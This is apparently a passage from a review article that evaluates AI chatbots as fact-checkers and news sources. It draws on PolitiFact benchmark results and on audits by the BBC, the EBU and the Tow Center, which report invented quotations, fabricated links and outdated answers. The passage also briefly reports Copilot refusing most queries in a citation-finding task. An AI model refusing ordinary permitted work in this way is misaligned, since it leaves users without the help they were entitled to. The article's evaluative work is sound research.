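| Model | Memory | Web search | Curated evidence | Search and curated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
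| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
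| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Picking one of the six labels at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.16 on these claims, slightly higher than the two smaller Llama models scored from memory. Always answering "false" would give a macro F1 of only 0.08 but an accuracy of 31 percent, higher than GPT-4o's 27 percent from memory. PolitiFact's articles had been online for years, so the training data probably included many of them, but the models reproduced few of the exact ratings.

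Some of these misses may have been cases where the model sensibly declined to give a rating, since many of the claims concern a viral image or video that it could not see. The paper gives abstention rates only for the tests with curated evidence, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o gave a wrong rating from memory and how often it declined.

Reasoning helped a little. Compared with similar standard models, o1 gained 0.12, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.06 and o3-mini gained 0.01, and the paper reports their average gain as 0.06. Including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which lost 0.03, lowers the average to 0.04. The small gain is not surprising, because longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

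Web search helped OpenAI's models far more, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and about 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's. Much of this gain probably came from PolitiFact itself. GPT-4o's search version gave at least one link in 64 percent of its answers, and in 46 percent it linked to the article that contained the reference verdict. Published fact-checks can change chatbots' answers quickly. Full Fact saw several chatbots correct wrong answers after its own checks appeared online.

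Gemini's scores fell slightly with search enabled. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking included none. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the Gemini models had difficulty finding useful pages. The test format may also have discouraged links, because the prompt told these models to return only a label and a justification, while OpenAI's models used a built-in formatting feature. But a missing link would not by itself lower the score, so the search either did not run or contributed very little to the verdicts.

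### How the curated evidence worked

The method is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. DeVerna and colleagues built their own collection to search instead of relying on the open web.

The researchers first gave GPT-3.5 each PolitiFact article with its verdict and had it summarise the article in one neutral paragraph. They also attached the verdict to the end of each summary. Two people compared 100 summaries with the originals. One judged all of them faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three. Newer models would not necessarily do better at this step. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent when summarising a document, compared with 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

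A small language model then converted each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

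PolitiFact's archive includes a claim by the congresswoman Sarah Jacobs that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 each cost the economy billions of dollars. To check it, the system turned the words "Sarah Jacobs claimed", followed by her statement, into an embedding, compared this with all 24,451 summaries in the database, and retrieved the nearest three, six or nine. The model being tested then received the claim and these summaries, with instructions to use the most relevant ones and to answer "not enough information" if none was relevant.

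Three summaries worked almost as well as nine, which is consistent with the retrieval results. The summary of the article about the claim was among the top three 96 percent of the time and the top six 98 percent, with a median rank of first. The amount and order of evidence may matter more with longer documents. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models' accuracy depended on how the evidence was arranged in the prompt.

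DeVerna and colleagues found that curated evidence improved macro F1 by an average of 233 percent, but this figure depends heavily on the low starting scores. Llama 3.2 11B had the largest gain, 351 percent with nine summaries, but still reached only 0.66. GPT-4o with web search gained 21 percent and reached 0.92, the best result in the study. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the research from the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, incorrectly describes the 233 percent as a rise in accuracy.

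The models were poor at judging when to abstain. In an appendix, DeVerna and colleagues count the decision to abstain as correct if the matching summary was missing from the prompt, and the decision to give a verdict as correct if the summary was there. The models gave a verdict on about 90 percent of claims, which was usually correct by this measure because retrieval had succeeded for 97 percent of claims. But they often gave a verdict when the summary was missing and abstained when it was present. A verdict given without the summary is not always wrong, since the model may have learned the answer in training, although its instructions were to abstain.

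GPT-4o was too cautious. With six summaries in the prompt, its accuracy was 86 percent, although the right summary was among them for 98 percent of claims. Its average precision was 0.97, so the labels it gave were nearly always correct, and most of the shortfall must have come from abstentions. Abstentions were almost twice as common on "pants on fire" claims as on claims overall. Retrieval also failed more often on these claims, so irrelevant summaries may have led the models to abstain.

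### Applying a fact-check and making one

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of language models is whether they have the right information, "not how models reason over information". The experiment does not support so broad a claim, because PolitiFact's reporters had already found the evidence, weighed it and chosen a label, and the summary included all of this. The model had to recognise which of six summaries was about the claim and copy its verdict.

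That takes some ability, since the smallest Llama model scored only 0.38 with the same help. But the score of 0.90 is evidence that a model can apply an existing fact-check, and is only weak evidence of how well it would check a new claim. A simple program that copied the verdict from the top-ranked summary might also have scored well. DeVerna and colleagues do not report testing one, so it is hard to tell how much the language models added to the retrieval.

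Two further tests would have helped. The researchers could have removed the verdict from each summary to see whether the models reached the same label from the evidence. They could also have removed the matching article and kept the rest of the database, since a fact-checker with a new claim has roughly that, an archive of old claims. They acknowledge that most of their claims were old and that the models could do worse on breaking news.

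Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, came closer to testing a model on new claims. They tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 2,513 true or false claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims with web evidence. They removed evidence from fact-checking sites, then estimated when each remaining page was published.

| Evidence given to Qwen3-14B | Accuracy |
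|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Only pages dated before the claim | 78.2% |
| Pages from any date | 84.4% |

When the model could read only pages available to a fact-checker at the time of the claim, its accuracy was about three points higher than when it relied on memory. Adding later pages raised accuracy by another six points. The first gain is probably an underestimate, because Lu and Setiawan found no dated earlier evidence for 54 percent of the claims, so the model had nothing to read for them. For claims with earlier evidence, accuracy was 82.4 percent with that evidence and 85.5 percent with pages from any date. These accuracies are for a different model choosing between two labels, so they aren't directly comparable with DeVerna and colleagues' scores. They suggest that evidence helps much less when nobody has already published the answer.

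Researchers knew about this problem before 2025. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2022 study by Glockner and colleagues, which found that the evidence in some fact-checking datasets often came from the article that announced the verdict. In a 2023 experiment, Quelle and Bovet removed fact-checking sites from the search results to avoid this problem.

GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory alone and 0.90 with PolitiFact's summaries, so the improvement must have come from the text in the prompt. Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed the cited evidence step by step and found that models relied more on memory than on the evidence, but reliance on memory can't explain GPT-4o's higher score with the summaries.

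Finding an old fact-check is still useful because politicians repeat themselves, and a reader who asks about a familiar false claim is better off with PolitiFact's answer than with a guess. But the method depends on fact-checkers continuing to publish. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Abels in 2023 that ChatGPT only knows things because someone found them out and reported them. Fact-checkers' archives also contain little about true claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8 percent of verdicts from 39 English-language fact-checking organisations were on true claims, while about half of the social media posts that users questioned were accurate.

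### Six labels or two

The low scores from memory look less alarming beside older results. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking*, in which GPT-3 judged nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims correctly when the only labels were true and false. With all six PolitiFact labels, its accuracy ranged from 10 percent on true claims to 47 percent on mostly true ones.

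Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, scored the same answers both ways. They used the developer interface to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022, with 500 for each label. In one condition the models answered from memory, and in the other they could search Google up to three times and read short previews of ten results each time. The prompt included the claim's date, and the models could answer "uncertain". The averages below are unweighted means of the accuracies the paper reports for each label.

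| Model and condition | Correct side of true or false | Exact label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5, web search | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-4, memory | 75% | 37% |
| GPT-4, web search | 78% | 34% |

GPT-4 with search correctly placed 78 percent of claims on the true or false side but gave the exact label for only 34 percent. Search raised the first score and slightly lowered the second. The published figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because Quelle and Bovet seem to have left out some answers, presumably the uncertain ones. With 500 claims per label, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but most of the published ones are not.

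Two-label scoring can also be unfair. Donald Trump said the Obama administration had given Iran $400 million in cash as a ransom. The model rated this half true, because the payment was real but its purpose was disputed. PolitiFact rated it mostly false for much the same reasons. The two ratings are adjacent on the scale, but Quelle and Bovet counted half true as true, so the model's answer was marked wrong by either method.

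Other errors were more serious. In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan said that the brewers Miller and Anheuser-Busch were no longer American companies. PolitiFact rated this true because their parent companies were overseas. The model had the date of the claim, but its search returned mostly later pages about Miller, which had changed owners in 2016. It answered "false", which would be wrong under any choice of labels.

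PolitiFact's labels also involve judgement, and the site notes that its editors have occasionally changed the rating a reporter recommended. PolitiFact renamed its fourth label from "barely true" to "mostly false" but hardly changed the definition. The difference between "false" and "pants on fire" is whether the claim is ridiculous, which is partly subjective.

In macro F1, confusing "false" with "pants on fire" counts as much as calling a true claim false. GPT-4o with search and summaries missed 36 percent of the "pants on fire" claims. It also wrongly labeled about 330 claims "false", which probably included most of the ones it missed. This error would hardly mislead a reader, but it lowered the F1 for "pants on fire" to 0.78, while most of the other labels scored 0.95 or more.

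Requiring exact agreement is fair if a newsroom wants software to assign PolitiFact ratings, but it is too strict for measuring how often a chatbot would mislead a reader. A score that penalised each answer by its distance from the reference verdict would be more informative. DeVerna and colleagues report neither such a score nor their results reduced to true or false, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether GPT-4o, working from memory, did better or worse than the 75 percent GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

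### The political lean of the cited sources

DeVerna and colleagues also examined which websites OpenAI's search models cited. The models cited PolitiFact most often, and other fact-checkers, the Associated Press, CNN and government sites were also common. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites, judged nearly 99 percent of the cited sources it had rated to be generally credible. But the sources leaned left. On a scale from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for one that only Republicans shared, the most common score was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. The lean remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

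DeVerna and colleagues leave the cause open. The models or the search systems may favour left-leaning outlets, or the most accurate sources on these claims may happen to have more Democratic readers. The measure describes a site's audience, not its content, so a government health agency could score as left-leaning only because more Democrats share its pages.

Commercial agreements may also affect which sources the models cite. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, describes a later audit in which 28.5 percent of Grok 4's answers linked to the BBC, compared with 0.2 percent of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The institute attributes the gap at least partly to the BBC's restrictions on AI companies that copy its pages. If publishers on one side of politics block these companies more often, citations will skew toward the other side even if the model has no political bias.

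There is some evidence that the models contribute to the lean. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to support or refute 12 political statements with headlines from ten named outlets, three on the right, three in the centre and four on the left. GPT-4o mini and Claude cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN clearly more often than the other seven, while 99.4 percent of Gemini's final answers named none of the ten. Most of the headlines seem to have been invented. A news search found nothing similar to 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 headlines. The search may have missed some real articles, but it is unlikely to have missed that many.

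DeVerna and colleagues did not test the verdicts for a political lean, and a lean in the sources does not prove one. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) looked for political bias in models' fact-checking and found signs of it in only a few models. Asking those models to be objective did not remove it.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have replaced all of these models with several newer generations, and the newer tests use different tasks. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes the test closest to the PolitiFact study. It used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading social media posts were, and validated the method on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The average score was 0.92 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones, so even true claims were scored as fairly misleading. With a cutoff of 0.86 between true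 and false, macro F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.48 for a program that always answered "false". The full-size GPT-5.4 did slightly better.

This is a modest result for a 2026 model on a task with only two labels, especially since the cutoff was based on scores for the same claims. But the set contained just 201 true or mostly true claims, so a few errors on those had a large effect. ChatGPT got all ten claims right in a small comparison in *Althea* (2026), but ten claims are too few to offset this result.

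Gemini's trouble with search seems to have been temporary. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Gemini 3 Flash erred on about one in 22 questions about recent news, and GPT-5 erred on about one in seven. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for factual questions with and without search.

| Model | Questions from memory | Questions with web search |
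|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of search. The models differ much more when they answer from memory than when they use search, which suggests that turning search off is riskier with some products than with others. But factual questions usually have one short answer, unlike many political claims.

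Newer models also do very well when researchers supply the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and scored 96.2 percent on paired claims in its development data. But a model can reach the right verdict for different reasons than a fact-checker would. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), only 19 percent of the reasoning examined from GPT-5 matched that of human fact-checkers on scientific claims. Most of the rest was still grounded in evidence, and 6 percent was not. Editors therefore still have to read a model's argument before publishing it, even when the label is correct.

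## Journalists' audits of chatbot news answers and their sources

Since late 2024, journalists at public broadcasters have asked chatbots ordinary news questions and read the whole answers, including the quotations, background and links that a test scoring only verdicts would ignore. In the largest of these audits, they found a significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Not all of those answers were false, and a large part of the figure comes from how Gemini handled its sources.

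### The BBC's hundred questions

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the BBC normally blocks AI companies from its websites but lifted the block for the test. A follow-up study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), lists the products as ChatGPT Enterprise running GPT-4o, Copilot Pro, the standard version of Gemini, and Perplexity Pro.

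Forty-five BBC journalists graded the answers on seven criteria, which The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* lists as accuracy, sources, impartiality, the separation of fact from opinion, added commentary, context and the handling of BBC content. The journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60 percent of its answers, and Perplexity did best, at just above 40 percent.

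Some of the faults were factual errors. Gemini's answer on vaping was that the health service advises smokers not to use vapes to quit, when the service recommends them. Copilot's figure for prisoners released early from British jails was wrong by a factor of three. ChatGPT and Perplexity applied a rise in the energy price cap to the whole United Kingdom, although the BBC articles they cited made clear that it did not cover Northern Ireland.

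Other faults would not show up in a true-or-false test. Gemini left readers to decide whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent or guilty, without giving due weight to her conviction. Copilot's only source for the latest on Scottish independence was a BBC live page from 2022.

Quotations were also unreliable. Sixty-two answers quoted BBC articles, and the reviewers found eight quotations that the chatbot had altered or that did not appear on the cited page. Tobitt reports this as a 13 percent error rate. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 23 percent.

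The BBC asked the companies to explain how they would fix the problems. Neither Tobitt's article nor The Decoder's includes a reply from any of them.

### Twenty-two broadcasters and 2,709 answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with the BBC on a larger scale. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the same four chatbots the same 30 core questions. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" This time the broadcasters used the free public versions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model.

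Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to the core questions. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

- **Accuracy** covered names, numbers, dates and events, with a separate rating for direct quotations.
- **Sourcing** meant whether the cited source supported the claims in the answer.
- **Opinion and fact** meant whether the answer made clear which was which, and whose opinion it was.
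- **Editorialisation** meant adding a point of view that was not in the cited source.
- **Context** meant giving a non-expert enough information not to be misled.

The reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31 percent), followed by accuracy (20 percent), context (14 percent) and distinguishing opinion from fact (6 percent).

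| Chatbot | Answers graded | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34 percent and the sourcing rate about 18 percent. The four chatbots had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18 and 22 percent, so an editor who switched from Gemini to Copilot would have got better links but hardly fewer factual errors.

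Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and 54 percent contained a source attribution that was wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini repeatedly attributed its points to CBC News but linked to five other sites. None of the other chatbots did this in more than 4 percent of answers.

The test may have encouraged this fault. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. If so, people who ask a question without naming an outlet would see fewer of these false credits than expected from the 72 percent figure, although they might still get answers without links.

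ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced links to pages that did not exist, some apparently on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on divisive subjects. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Flemish broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three, and one of the unused articles was about a 2012 mumps outbreak.

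Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, reviewers found significant issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Chatbots had the most trouble with fast-moving stories, long chains of events and disputed descriptions, which are also common reasons for consulting a fact-checker.

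### Whether the chatbots improved

The BBC took part in both studies, so its graded answers, 362 in the first round and 237 in the second, give a rough measure of change over the six months.

| BBC answers with significant issues | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall is too large to be due to sampling, but the six-point fall in accuracy problems could easily have happened by chance with this many answers. Gemini accounts for much of the fall in accuracy problems, with a drop from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement. Copilot's significant sourcing issues fell from 27 to 10 percent.

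These comparisons are imperfect because the questions changed and the BBC moved from mostly paid products to free ones, which would normally make the second round's results worse. The EBU also mentions small differences in method and definitions, and treats the comparison only as a sign of the general trend.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an Advanced Television article about an EBU event in Geneva that July, still used the October 2025 figures, so the EBU had probably not published another round by then. The companies have since replaced the models the EBU tested.

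*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, an audit of six chatbots that ran from February 9 to 22, is the closest thing to a 2026 update. According to Stanford HAI, many of the chatbots got more than 90 percent of same-day news questions right, but they did worse in Hindi and much worse when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. The questions were multiple-choice, so the score left out invented quotations, missing context and bad links. The result suggests that chatbots had become good at picking out the main fact of a recent story, but it can't show whether the EBU's 45 percent figure has fallen.

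### A dead pope and an invented quotation

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. When asked at the end of May, ChatGPT (in Swedish), Copilot and Gemini (both in Dutch) all named Francis as the current pope.

The three answers went wrong in different ways. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death, so its search had found the fact it needed. Yet the same reply said he was still pope, which had been true for twelve years until his death. ChatGPT linked to a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle and to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which has nothing to do with the papacy. The instruction to use Yle's material may have steered the search towards the broadcaster's name. Gemini gave no links and advised the user to look for articles about Pope Francis on the website of the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

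Few people would be misled by this error, because the new pope had been front-page news for weeks. The same mistake is harder to notice when it involves a less prominent office. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. Copilot answered a question about Portugal's elections with the 2024 results, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

In the second case, the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, as saying that its members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 without compensation. In the BBC article it cited, Graham had said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of that size "with no mitigation".

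The meaning is about the same, but Perplexity replaced nearly every important word and kept the quotation marks. It seems to have paraphrased the article and presented the paraphrase as speech. Two more quotations, one attributed to the union and one to a city council spokesperson, were not in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them elsewhere.

A verdict test would miss these errors, because the answer could describe the dispute entirely correctly while a reporter who copied its quotations would publish words that nobody said. The only way to prevent this is to open the linked article and search for the exact words, which takes about a minute per quotation.

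Across the EBU study, 1,053 answers contained direct quotations, and 12 percent of those answers had significant problems with the quotations. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which quoted least often. The overall rate is close to the 13 percent in the first BBC test, although that test counted only quotations from the BBC.

### Answers that sound certain

The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5 percent), compared with 3 percent in the first BBC test. Gemini had refused 90 of 100 questions about the British election in 2024, but by the following summer it was apparently much less likely to refuse.

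Reviewers complained that the chatbots rarely expressed uncertainty. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". According to OpenAI research cited by the EBU, models learn to guess because they are trained to do well on tests, most of which give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

Gemini rejected a true premise when Yle and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Training a chatbot to challenge its users' assumptions therefore helps only if it has the facts right.

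Another mistake relevant to fact-checking was treating a lack of evidence as a denial. Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Fact-checkers often find no evidence, and they have to report that as an absence of evidence.

### What the broadcasters' percentages measure

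An answer with correct facts can still have a "significant issue" if it has a bad link, and so can one that leaves out important background. The Decoder notes that in the first BBC test even a small mistake counted as significant if it might mislead a reader. The EBU's examples of inaccuracy include one that a fact-checker might well rate "partly true". Gemini said a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law only banned their sale and supply.

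An answer rated as having significant issues may still get the central fact right. Reviewers found significant issues other than sourcing in 18 percent of the answers to "Is Türkiye in the EU?", but it is unlikely that so many got the membership wrong. In one of them, Perplexity had rewritten the end of a European Parliament statement and presented it as a quotation. The 20 percent rate for accuracy issues is the study's closest measure of factual error, but it also includes misquotation, and it comes from news questions rather than tasks that ask a chatbot to judge whether a claim is true.

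The graders also had a stake in the result because they were journalists assessing a rival source of news. One criterion concerned opinions the chatbot had attributed to their own organisation. CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The BBC used its first study to call for regulation. After the second study, EBU members pressed regulators to enforce existing laws, and the EBU joined a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", according to the German broadcaster DW, which had taken part in that study.

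There is still good reason to use such graders, because a journalist who covers a subject will catch errors that others miss. The worst errors are also easy to check, and an answer naming Francis as pope in late May is wrong whoever grades it. The percentages are less certain, since other graders might have drawn the line between "some" and "significant" elsewhere. The Decoder suggested bringing in independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. Including news summaries by human writers, without telling the graders which were which, would have limited grader bias and measured human error at little expense. Without that comparison, nobody knows what share of ordinary journalism would pass the same test.

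### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight public chatbots could identify the sources of news excerpts, a task that takes almost no judgement to grade. Its researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked each chatbot for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports the results of these 1,600 queries.

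The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37 percent, and xAI's Grok 3 had the highest, 94 percent. ChatGPT's search tool misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times, and never declined to answer. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), 28 percent of ChatGPT's answers were completely right and 57 percent were completely wrong. Gemini gave one completely correct answer. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links.

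Copilot declined more queries than it answered, which made it nearly useless for the task. But a reporter who gets a refusal loses only the time it takes to try a search engine, while a wrong attribution may end up in print.

Some publishers had blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for the chatbots, so not every failure was the chatbot's fault. A blocked chatbot should have declined to answer, but most seldom did. Blocking can't explain Copilot's refusals, since none of the 20 publishers had blocked its crawler. Commercial agreements did not guarantee better results. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to a group with an OpenAI partnership, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts.

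The Tow Center asked all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither company addressed the findings. OpenAI said it helps users discover quality content through quotes and clear links, and that it had worked with partners to improve citations. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

The test is more relevant to fact-checking than its odd format suggests, because checking a claim often involves tracing a quotation to its origin. But the researchers ran each query only once, and the February 2025 products they tested are now very old. The Next Web claims that the numbers have not improved since, based on a May 2026 study by the startup Forum AI. That study used different questions and did not repeat the excerpt test, so it can't show whether results on that test have improved.

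### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how often the pages cited in chatbots' answers about disputed claims supported the text. They presented their paper, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. In the second half of 2025, they entered these claims into the public websites of ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They did not test Copilot or Gemini.

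The researchers entered each claim six times, using three prompts written as if by a fact-checker asking whether it was true and three as if by a believer looking for confirmation. They rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that scores news outlets for reliability. They then used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to split each answer into single factual statements and compare these with the text of the cited pages.

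| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average links per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Share of rated links to credible sites | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Share of rated links to non-credible sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Factual statements that cited pages supported | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |

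The sources look safer in the second and third rows than in the fourth. Only about one in fifty of GPT-5's rated links went to a non-credible site, but a typical conversation had 20 links, and 15 percent of the conversations contained at least one disinformation site. A user who opens only one or two links will probably miss the disinformation site, even though the model may have drawn on it.

Posing as a believer made little difference. The share of GPT-4o's links that were non-credible rose from 1.8 to 2.7 percent, with overlapping margins of error, and the other three assistants changed less. The share of supported statements changed by little more than one percentage point at most for any assistant. This is mildly reassuring, but Vykopal and colleagues did not score the verdicts, so an assistant could have cited credible pages and still told the believer what they wanted to hear.

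The support figures could be too low or too high. Llama received only the five most similar passages of 500 characters each, so it may have missed support elsewhere on a page. Where a statement had no link of its own, the researchers compared it with every page cited in the conversation, which may have overstated support. The claims were also old enough to have published fact-checks. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89 percent of conversations, so the assistants could again draw on professional fact-checks, as GPT-4o could in the study by DeVerna and colleagues.

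A larger test covered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The overviews run on a custom version of Gemini, so the test's findings do not apply to the Gemini app. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches from an American location between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed 100 of its decisions and agreed with 98.

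The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. For 7.0 percent of the claims, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4 percent, the pages disagreed with one another. One overview put the Artemis II spacecraft in orbit around the Moon, while its own source said the craft would only loop around it. An unsupported claim may still be true. Another overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, which could well be correct, although none of its sources mentioned this.

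The 11 percent rate of unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube or other social platforms, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. On politics, 94 percent of claims had support, though Google showed overviews for only 7.5 percent of political searches.

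This rate also looks much better than the EBU's partly because it counts individual claims rather than whole answers. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, and only 42 percent of overviews had support for every one. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random, that figure would have been nearer 22 percent (0.89 to the 13th power), so they cluster in certain overviews. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the overview.

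### Forum AI's election questions

Forum AI, a startup co-founded in 2025 by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but did not test Copilot. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on May 20 that 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

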